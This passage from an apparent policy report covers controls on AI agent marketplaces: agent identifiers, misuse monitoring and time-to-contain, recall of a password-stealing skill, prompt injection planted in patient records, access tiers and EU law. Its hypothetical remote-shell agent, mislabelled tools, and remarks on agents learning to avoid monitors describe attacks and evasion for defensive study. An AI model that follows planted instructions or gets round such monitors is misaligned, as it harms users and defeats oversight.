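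An operator could use the same approach to group records by listing and version, which might reveal a malicious publisher, though Brown and colleagues did not test this.

### Agent identifiers

In January 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An identifier could be a label attached to each web request. It could point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's model, tools, permissions and goals, and the people responsible for it. A regulator that received reports of a scam could look up the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut down the agent.

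By the end of 2025, few agents identified themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents. Only seven had both a published stable name and a published range of network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Traffic from six looked like that of an ordinary browser. For 21, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI.

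Anyone can copy a name, so a stronger identifier uses a cryptographic signature, which a website can check and an impostor can't easily forge. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its requests. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* announced that the company, which handles traffic for many websites, would recognise signed agents and let business customers set rules for them as a group. A common standard is still in progress. A proposal by Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, became a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, on 1 September 2026.

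A signature identifies the agent service that sent a request, but not the user's intent. If agent C signed its requests, those it made for the administrator and for the intruder would carry the same signature. A website operator who noticed an attack could report it to the company that runs the agent, which would have to find the user in its own records.

### Stopping misuse in time

Suppose agent C makes 30 calls a minute and a monitor raises an alarm. If a person takes 20 minutes to review it, the agent makes another 600 calls in the meantime. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), proposes measuring "Time-to-Contain" alongside other security figures. The table uses invented numbers to compare three responses.

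| Response to the alarm | Calls before the agent stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person, who reviews it after 20 minutes | 600 | The harm may be complete before the review |
| Alert a person and limit the agent to 3 calls a minute | 60 | One call may be enough to do the damage |
| Suspend the agent automatically within 10 seconds | 5 | A false alarm stops honest work |

Human review alone is too slow for an agent working at this speed. In the split-up tasks that Pramod and colleagues tested, the median harm window was ten messages. If half were tool calls, agent C would pass through the window in ten seconds.

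Rate limits work best against harm that needs many calls, such as mass emailing. They do little against a single command that deletes every backup. The operator would need to hold such a command until somebody approves it.

Chan and colleagues suggest pausing suspicious activity until the company running the agent can verify that the user approved it, as banks do with unusual payments. If an intruder controls the administrator's account, a question sent to that account will reach the intruder, so the company would have to contact the administrator another way, perhaps by phone. A sudden pause can also cause damage, for instance by leaving an update half-installed. One compromise is to let the agent finish the current step and hold any new call that would change something or send data out.

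None of these responses can retrieve data the agent has already sent. After such a loss, the record still helps identify which files left the company and which passwords need replacing.

### Recalling a skill

When the publisher is the attacker, suspending one user's agent leaves everyone else exposed, so the operator also has to withdraw the listing and deal with the copies already installed. Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill that collected passwords and access keys from software developers throughout July 2026. People had installed it more than 1.7 million times before the campaign was disrupted in early August. The hosting platforms removed the listings and code within 12 hours of being notified, but copies remained on users' computers, in other people's projects and on sites that had copied the listing.

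Li and colleagues consider 12 hours fast for a marketplace. The main obstacle was that the standard for skills has no way to send a withdrawal notice to every copy. An operator that runs the agents itself can disable the skill for all its users at once, but one that only distributes files needs a list of who installed which version, and those users then have to act on its warning.

Deleting a malicious skill may not end the attack. A skill can change the agent's settings or write instructions into the files the agent reads each time it starts, and these changes remain after the skill is gone. A full recall would include checking those files and replacing any stolen keys.

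### Measured effects on tool misuse

The monitoring experiments measured detection in simulations, so they don't show how much monitoring prevents tool misuse in a real service. Zhang and colleagues' tests provide stronger evidence of prevention, because their guard sharply reduced completed harmful tasks. But those tests were also simulated, and the guard checked calls within a single session.

A study of a working medical application doesn't fill this gap. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) used five language models to compare an insecure agent that wrote medical reports with a redesigned version. The attacks planted instructions in patient records or reference material. In 200 paired trials, successful attacks fell from 73 to 35. The redesign changed many things at once, including which data each agent received, which tools it could call and how the application built its prompts.

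Of the 43 attacks that stopped working, a list of permitted tools blocked 6 and automatic screening of requests blocked at most 6. The list is a form of permissioning. Screening counts as monitoring, but its effect was small and uncertain. Kearns did not measure how logging affected attacks, although the logs recorded the models attempting the six forbidden calls and the tool list blocking them.

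### Privacy and false alarms

A record of an agent's work also contains details about its user, because the arguments of a tool call can include medical questions, private messages or a company's plans. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or the companies running agents could use such information for unjustified surveillance.

They point out that real-time monitoring can work without long-term storage, much as a filter can delete a harmful text message without keeping a copy. Some cloud companies already offered business customers monitoring without lasting logs, and Google's version kept data for 72 hours. Keeping data only briefly protects privacy but limits what an operator can find. An operator with 72 hours of data could not connect a series of weekly scans. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built also depends on keeping suspicious requests and comparing them with other users'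 requests.

Restricting access to the records can reduce the conflict. An analyst could search logs with names removed and learn who a user is only after showing a third party a good reason. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to approve agents and limit their requests without tying a request to a specific sender. Such a system can slow an abusive agent but gives investigators less help in finding the person behind it.

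False alarms also become a serious problem at scale. The cross-account monitor was tested with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. If it performed as well on a service with a million harmless conversations a day and 100 harmful campaigns, it would catch about 66 campaigns and interrupt 14,700 harmless conversations. Reviewing those interruptions at one minute each would take 245 hours a day. The real results would probably be worse, because harmful conversations would be much rarer than in the test.

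Administrators and security staff might set off these alarms more often than other users, since their normal work resembles an attack. Brown and colleagues allowed ordinary defensive work in their tests but treated every hacking exercise as forbidden, so their results don't show whether the monitor could distinguish an authorised security tester from a criminal.

### Agents that report to nobody

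All of this assumes that someone other than the user holds the record of what an agent did. A person who downloads a skill and runs an agent on their own computer can switch logging off or never set it up. Stein's counts of published tools can show what such agents might do, but not what they have done.

A company can search its own computers for agents that employees run without approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that recognises these agents by traces such as program names, installation folders, browser extensions and MCP configuration files. These traces show that an agent is present, but the company would need other records to learn what the employee used it for.

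When an agent runs on a private computer, detecting it depends on the outside services it uses. A company that hosts the language model can monitor requests to it, and Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large groups of agents from their use of computing power. Neither method would detect a single agent that someone runs at home with an open model. The remaining evidence is in the logs of the websites and services it contacts.

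## Policy controls in marketplaces and in law

Permission checks and monitors implement someone's decision about what to allow. A written rule becomes a control only if it is precise enough to apply, a person or system applies it, and breaking it has a consequence.

### From a written rule to a refusal

If the operator of the office catalogue adopts the rule "no remote-shell agents for unverified accounts", software can't apply it until the operator makes it more precise. The operator has to define a remote shell, perhaps as any tool that accepts a free-form command and runs it on another machine. It also has to decide what verifies an account, such as an identity document or confirmation from an employer, and whether the rule hides agent C from search results, prevents its installation or blocks each call to the shell.

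The machine-readable version can then be short:

deny if agent.remote_shell = true and account.verified = false

The result depends on two records, one about the agent and one about the account.

| Who asks for agent C | Record of the account | Record of the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Verified | Remote shell | Allowed |
| Intruder with a new account | Unverified | Remote shell | Refused |
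| Intruder with the administrator's account | Verified | Remote shell | Allowed |
| Intruder with a new account, after the publisher labels the shell an "update checker" | Unverified | No remote shell | Allowed |

The rule stops only one of the three intruders. Catching the stolen account would require another identity check when someone requests the shell. Catching the mislabelled agent would require the operator to use the agent's files to determine what it can do, as Pandey and colleagues proposed, instead of relying on the publisher's label.

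A refusal should name the rule and the record behind it, so that an honest user knows what to do next. An administrator with a new account can verify the account. Another user may object that the agent is misclassified because its tool runs only three fixed commands, and the operator then has to correct the agent's record. A user may also accept that the account and agent records are correct and ask for an exception, for example to make an urgent repair. If the publisher deliberately hid the agent's shell access, the publisher should be penalized and could lose the listing or the account.

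### What marketplaces require of publishers

Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories of plugins, which are packages that contain skills, connections to tool servers, or both. They apply their rules mostly before a plugin is listed. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set the conditions for listing, and its *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the review. ClawHub lets people publish openly and relies more on later enforcement, under OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* and *Moderation and Account Safety*. The official MCP Registry, a public list of tool servers, advises its users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

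| Catalogue | Publisher's identity | Review | Examples of banned entries | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (plugins) | Control of the plugin's code on GitHub, and verified contact details | Security scan of every version; by default, a person then publishes it | Money transfers, advertising, hidden instructions | One per refusal or rejection |
| OpenAI | Verified person or business | Automated checks and a review before listing; daily scans of tool servers afterwards | Money transfers, malware, covert surveillance | By replying to the rejection email; separate appeals against automated findings |
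| OpenClaw (ClawHub) | Publisher account | Automated checks, user reports and staff review | Account takeover, scams, disguised installation commands | Rescan or appeal form |
| MCP Registry | Control of the name under which the server appears | Leaves code scanning to others | Malware, spam, hacking tools | Public request on GitHub |

Checking that a publisher controls a GitHub project shows that the publisher can change the code, but not who the publisher is. OpenAI's identity verification gives an investigator a person or company to contact. Neither check is evidence of good intentions, but both make it harder to open a new account after a ban. This matters because two accounts published most of the malicious ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues collected.

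Some rules address the promotional descriptions that swayed models in the tests by Sneh and colleagues. OpenAI prohibits descriptions that push the model towards one plugin, and gives "pick_me" and "best" as examples of tool names to avoid. OpenClaw bans inflated download counts and large numbers of near-identical listings. The rules are easiest to enforce against obvious promotion, because an entry that a publisher has reworded many times to match requests may read like an ordinary description.

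None of the four rulebooks specifically bans an honest remote shell, but two design rules could affect agent C. OpenAI requires publishers to list each operation as a separate tool and forbids using a general-purpose executor to reach operations that reviewers have not seen. On a strict reading, agent C's publisher would have to replace the shell with separate tools for listing programs and installing updates. For connectors, which are MCP servers that users link to Claude, Anthropic rejects any tool that combines safe and unsafe types of web request. It also requires labels for read-only and destructive tools, and Claude always asks the user before running a tool labelled destructive.

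Both rules apply least privilege to the catalogue, because a permission system can allow one narrow tool and block another. But publishers supply the labels, and OpenAI notes that these labels do not grant permission or replace access checks. A mislabelled tool therefore still needs an independent check when the agent calls it.

Review also has to continue after listing. If OpenAI's daily scan flags a change to a tool's definition, OpenAI puts the change on hold and keeps the earlier approved definition in use. If a new version of a plugin fails Anthropic's security scan, later versions have to wait for a person to clear the plugin. Connectors are harder to control because their code runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic warns that developers can change a connector's tools at any time, and that its "Verified" label is not a security audit.

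### Gatekeeping and ways around a ban

Preparing for a review takes a larger share of a small publisher's resources than of a large one's. For a plugin that connects to a tool server, OpenAI asks for five test cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it shouldn't, and a video demonstration. If users must sign in, the publisher must also provide a working test account. A company with a compliance team can prepare these materials easily, but a volunteer may give up.

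The operator may also compete with the publishers it reviews. OpenAI requires plugins to offer something its products can't already do, which could exclude a rival to one of its own features. OpenAI may also give popular and useful plugins better placement, which can make already popular plugins more popular. Anthropic's directory terms let it remove software at any time and for any reason.

Anthropic answers part of this objection by promising free listing in its connector directory, the same review process for everyone and no faster track for favoured companies. The same process can still burden some publishers more than others. Operators could reduce this disparity by asking for less evidence when a tool has little authority, so that a read-only inventory tool would need a brief check and a remote shell would need the full review. An appeal to someone outside the company would help with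 conflicts of interest, which remain when the operator hears the appeal itself.

Strict rules may also send people to catalogues with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude tools that transfer money, yet Stein found well over a thousand public MCP servers with payment tools. Anthropic's ban keeps such tools out of its directory's search results, but the company explains that Claude users can still connect to an unlisted server if they have its web address.

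A marketplace's refusal may still matter for beginners, who are less likely to know where else to look. An operator that worries about losing honest users could list a powerful tool but offer it only to verified accounts. None of the marketplaces publishes figures on how many people leave after a refusal, so the size of that loss is unknown. A company can also limit which catalogues its employees' agents may use.

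### Who gets Anthropic's malware scan

In November 2026, Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* reported that Anthropic checks Claude's add-ons for malware only for companies on its Enterprise plan. This is correct for skills and plugins that people upload to their own organisation, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. But skills are available on every plan, including the free one, according to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*.

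The report's claim is too broad, because Anthropic scans every version of a plugin in the public directory before it goes live. A ten-person company that installs a plugin from the directory therefore benefits from a scan. If an employee uploads a skill from another website, the company gets no scan unless it has an Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats according to Novaknown.

On an Enterprise plan, a scan takes one to two minutes and ends in a pass, a warning or a fail. A fail blocks the item, but an organisation's owner, or a member with the right permission, can allow that version anyway. The scan skips tool servers and anything the organisation installed before turning scanning on. Anthropic also excludes organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have arranged for Anthropic to retain no data, or use settings for US health-privacy law, although these organisations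 are likely to hold sensitive information. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that skills uploaded through the company's API are not scanned either.

Novaknown compares this with Microsoft's marketplace for the VS Code editor, which scans every extension and uninstalls blocked ones at no charge. The comparison is fairest for Anthropic's public directory, since VS Code's marketplace is also public. But the criticism about small companies is reasonable, because they are the least likely to have someone who can read a skill's code. A good detector can cost well under a cent per skill, so computing costs alone are unlikely to justify the restriction, though handling warnings and false alarms may cost more.

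### Access tiers

Most marketplace rules require vetting of the publisher and the tool. Access tiers also require vetting of the user, so an operator can offer a powerful tool to only some people.

In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with different access rules. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A security team can therefore get help with work that closely resembles an attack without Anthropic relaxing the safeguards for the public.

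The earlier formula for completed harmful tasks, H = N × f × (1 − r) × s, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts, the recommender finds a capable agent for 80% of them, and 40% of the attempts that get past refusals and controls succeed. If refusals and controls stop half of the attempts, H is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 160. If stricter ones stop 90%, H is 32.

Now suppose the operator keeps the strict safeguards for the public but relaxes them for approved organisations, and that thieves or dishonest staff make 50 of the 1,000 attempts through approved accounts. In this invented example, the public's 950 attempts lead to about 30 completed tasks and the other 50 lead to 8, for a total of about 38. Vetting matters because the total would rise to about 70 if 300 of the attempts came from approved accounts.

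A recommender could use tiers for agents in the same way. Everyone in the office might see agent A, the IT staff might also see agent B, and two named administrators might see agent C. Model access and tool access need separate decisions. A biomedical team approved for Mythos 5.2 doesn't need a shell on the office computers, and agent C could delete files while running on Fable 5.2.

Tiers have the same gatekeeping problem, since a large security company can prove its purpose more easily than an independent researcher can. An operator could accept a reference from a university or a client and grant access for one project only. That still takes work from both the operator and the applicant, and some legitimate users won't get access.

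*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a similar approach for companies that supply computing power, modelled on the rule that banks must know their customers. Such checks are easier for a company with a few large customers who rent computers for months than for a service that receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. The paper assesses 20 ways to govern AI models in use and finds that 15 already have a basis in commercial products. Their readiness assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium capability. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own model.

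A person who runs an open model on their own computer also escapes these tiers. Ansari notes that further training can remove a model's built-in safeguards, but that platform controls outside the model can survive. For example, a bank can still refuse a payment from a self-hosted agent. The case for tiers is therefore strongest for services that someone else has to provide, and for people who would struggle to build an equivalent agent themselves.

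### Permissions tied to an agent's role

Vetting a user doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every agent in a market register one or more roles, such as "data analyst" or "code executor". The market's software would then allow the agent to use only the functions and data that belong to those roles. Each agent, including any created by other agents, would also have an unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity.

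In the office, agent B could register as a network scanner. If its publisher later added a remote shell, calls to the shell would fail until the operator approved a new role. Agent C would need a role such as "remote administrator" from the start, and the recommender could exclude agents with that role from an ordinary employee's results. The operator could then use an agent's role, and not just its description, to judge its authority.

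The protection depends on how narrow the roles are, and a "code executor" can do almost anything that code can do. Even a suitable role is usually broader than one task needs, so agent C would still need a separate limit for each task.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. This would attach a direct financial penalty to breaches, but it would also favour owners who can afford the deposit. According to the paper, safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so less careful competitors may win customers. A recommender that favours cheaper agents, as the reranking models in Cisco's tests did, could make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues propose a safety certificate that customers would pay more for, but this works only if customers trust the certificate and care about it.

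The proposal concerns a future economy of interacting agents, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It also recommends hiding details of the market's monitoring from the agents, so they can't learn to avoid it. An operator who does this can still tell a publisher which rule an agent broke and show the evidence, because the publisher can appeal without knowing the exact threshold that set off an alarm.

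### Who can apply which control

An Australian framework separates controls according to who is able to apply them. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared it for the federal industry department, and it does not commit the government to any policy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them.
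- Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. None of them can control all the agents alone.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

If the office company builds agent C and runs it from its own catalogue, it can remove the shell for everyone. If it gets agent C from a marketplace, it can refuse to install the agent or withhold administrator credentials, but only the marketplace operator can withdraw the listing for other customers. On the open internet, there may be no operator with that power.

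The framework covers failures that arise when agents interact. Reid and colleagues exclude cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules, so it doesn't analyse the intruder or the malicious administrator. Its main principle, that it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for a control they could not apply, still helps with both. The table applies that principle to agent C.

| Party | What it can control | A failure for which it would be responsible |
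|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's refusals and access to less restricted versions | The model agrees to an openly malicious request to destroy backups |
| Publisher | The agent's code, tools and description | The entry calls the shell an "update checker" |
| Operator | Screening, labels, ranking and removal | The recommender offers agent C to an unverified account |
| Deploying organisation | Credentials, staff permissions and local logs | Every employee can use the administrator's credentials through agent C |
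| User | The request and the approval of major actions | An administrator knowingly asks for the backups' deletion |

Several parties can be responsible for the same incident. If an intruder with a new account deletes the backups, the intruder is to blame, but the operator should not have shown agent C to that account, and the company should not have connected the agent to administrator credentials. Neither the operator nor the company can use the other's failure to excuse its own.

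Contracts may divide the costs differently. Under the terms for Anthropic's directories, Anthropic has no duty to monitor listed software, and developers promise to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their software. It is reasonable for developers to bear this cost when their code is at fault, but less so when the harm came from a careless ranking. A volunteer developer may be unable to pay in either case.

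### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, companies that build AI systems on them, and organisations that use those systems. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

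This classification depends on the agent's intended use, not its privileges. Agent C would probably not be high-risk in an ordinary office, although it can erase every computer there, while a much weaker agent that helps decide who gets a university place could be. An operator that only lists other companies' agents may count as a distributor, but the Act's duties for distributors likewise concern high-risk systems.

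The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers will then have to meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these requirements suit agents, because the Act assumes that a system's boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent's tools, however, can change in a single update.

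The duties of model providers already apply. The strictest are for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must identify and reduce such risks. The Act contains little on deliberate misuse, but a voluntary code of practice for model providers includes extensive measures against it and strong cybersecurity.

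In December 2026, the Act therefore affects an agent catalogue mainly through the models its agents use. It may lead a provider to make its model refuse harmful requests more often, which raises r in the formula. It does not generally require the catalogue's operator to check whether a user should have a remote shell. A model provider also can't foresee every set of tools that others will connect to its model, so its risk assessment may miss the combination that makes agent C dangerous.

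### The Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers online platforms that store information for their users and make it available to the public. A public marketplace with outside publishers appears to fit this definition, while a company's internal catalogue does not. The Act's definition of a recommender system includes software that orders search results, so it probably covers a marketplace's ranking of agents for a request.

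Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. A marketplace might have to disclose that it ranks agents by how well their descriptions match a request. It would not have to consider privilege in its ranking or put agent A above agent C, but the explanation could help a company notice that the ranking ignores risk.

Article 30 applies to platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders. The platform must collect identifying details from traders before letting them sell there. This would cover a business that sells agents to consumers, but probably not a hobbyist who shares a free skill. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles, so a new marketplace could grow considerably before either applied.

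The Act also requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove something. These duties help against a skill that steals passwords, but they help less with agent C, because an accurately described remote shell is legal to distribute.

### Product liability

The EU's new rules on defective products, set out in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), apply to software placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The published text covered products released "after" 9 December, which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected to "after 8 December". Products already on the market before the rules apply stay under the old rules.

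The directive extends the definition of a product to software, and online platforms can be liable in some circumstances, according to the European Parliament's summary. People can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, and the EU Reporter notes that the rules ease the burden of proof when a case is technically complex. That could help someone who has to show which of an agent's many steps caused the damage. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a failure to provide security updates can count as a defect, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract. A publisher's promise to cover a marketplace's costs may therefore determine which of the two companies pays, but it doesn't remove an injured person's claim.

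If a fault in agent C deletes an employee's family photographs from a laptop, the employee might have a claim against the company that made the agent. The employer could not claim under the directive for its lost backups, because the directive compensates only natural persons. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude many skills in public marketplaces.

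Misuse is harder to fit into these rules because agent C works as designed even when it deletes the photographs on an intruder's instructions. The employee would have to argue that a remote shell without proper access checks lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court might accept this if the maker supplied the agent with administrator access open to everyone. The argument would be weaker if the maker had restricted the shell and the employer had removed the restriction.
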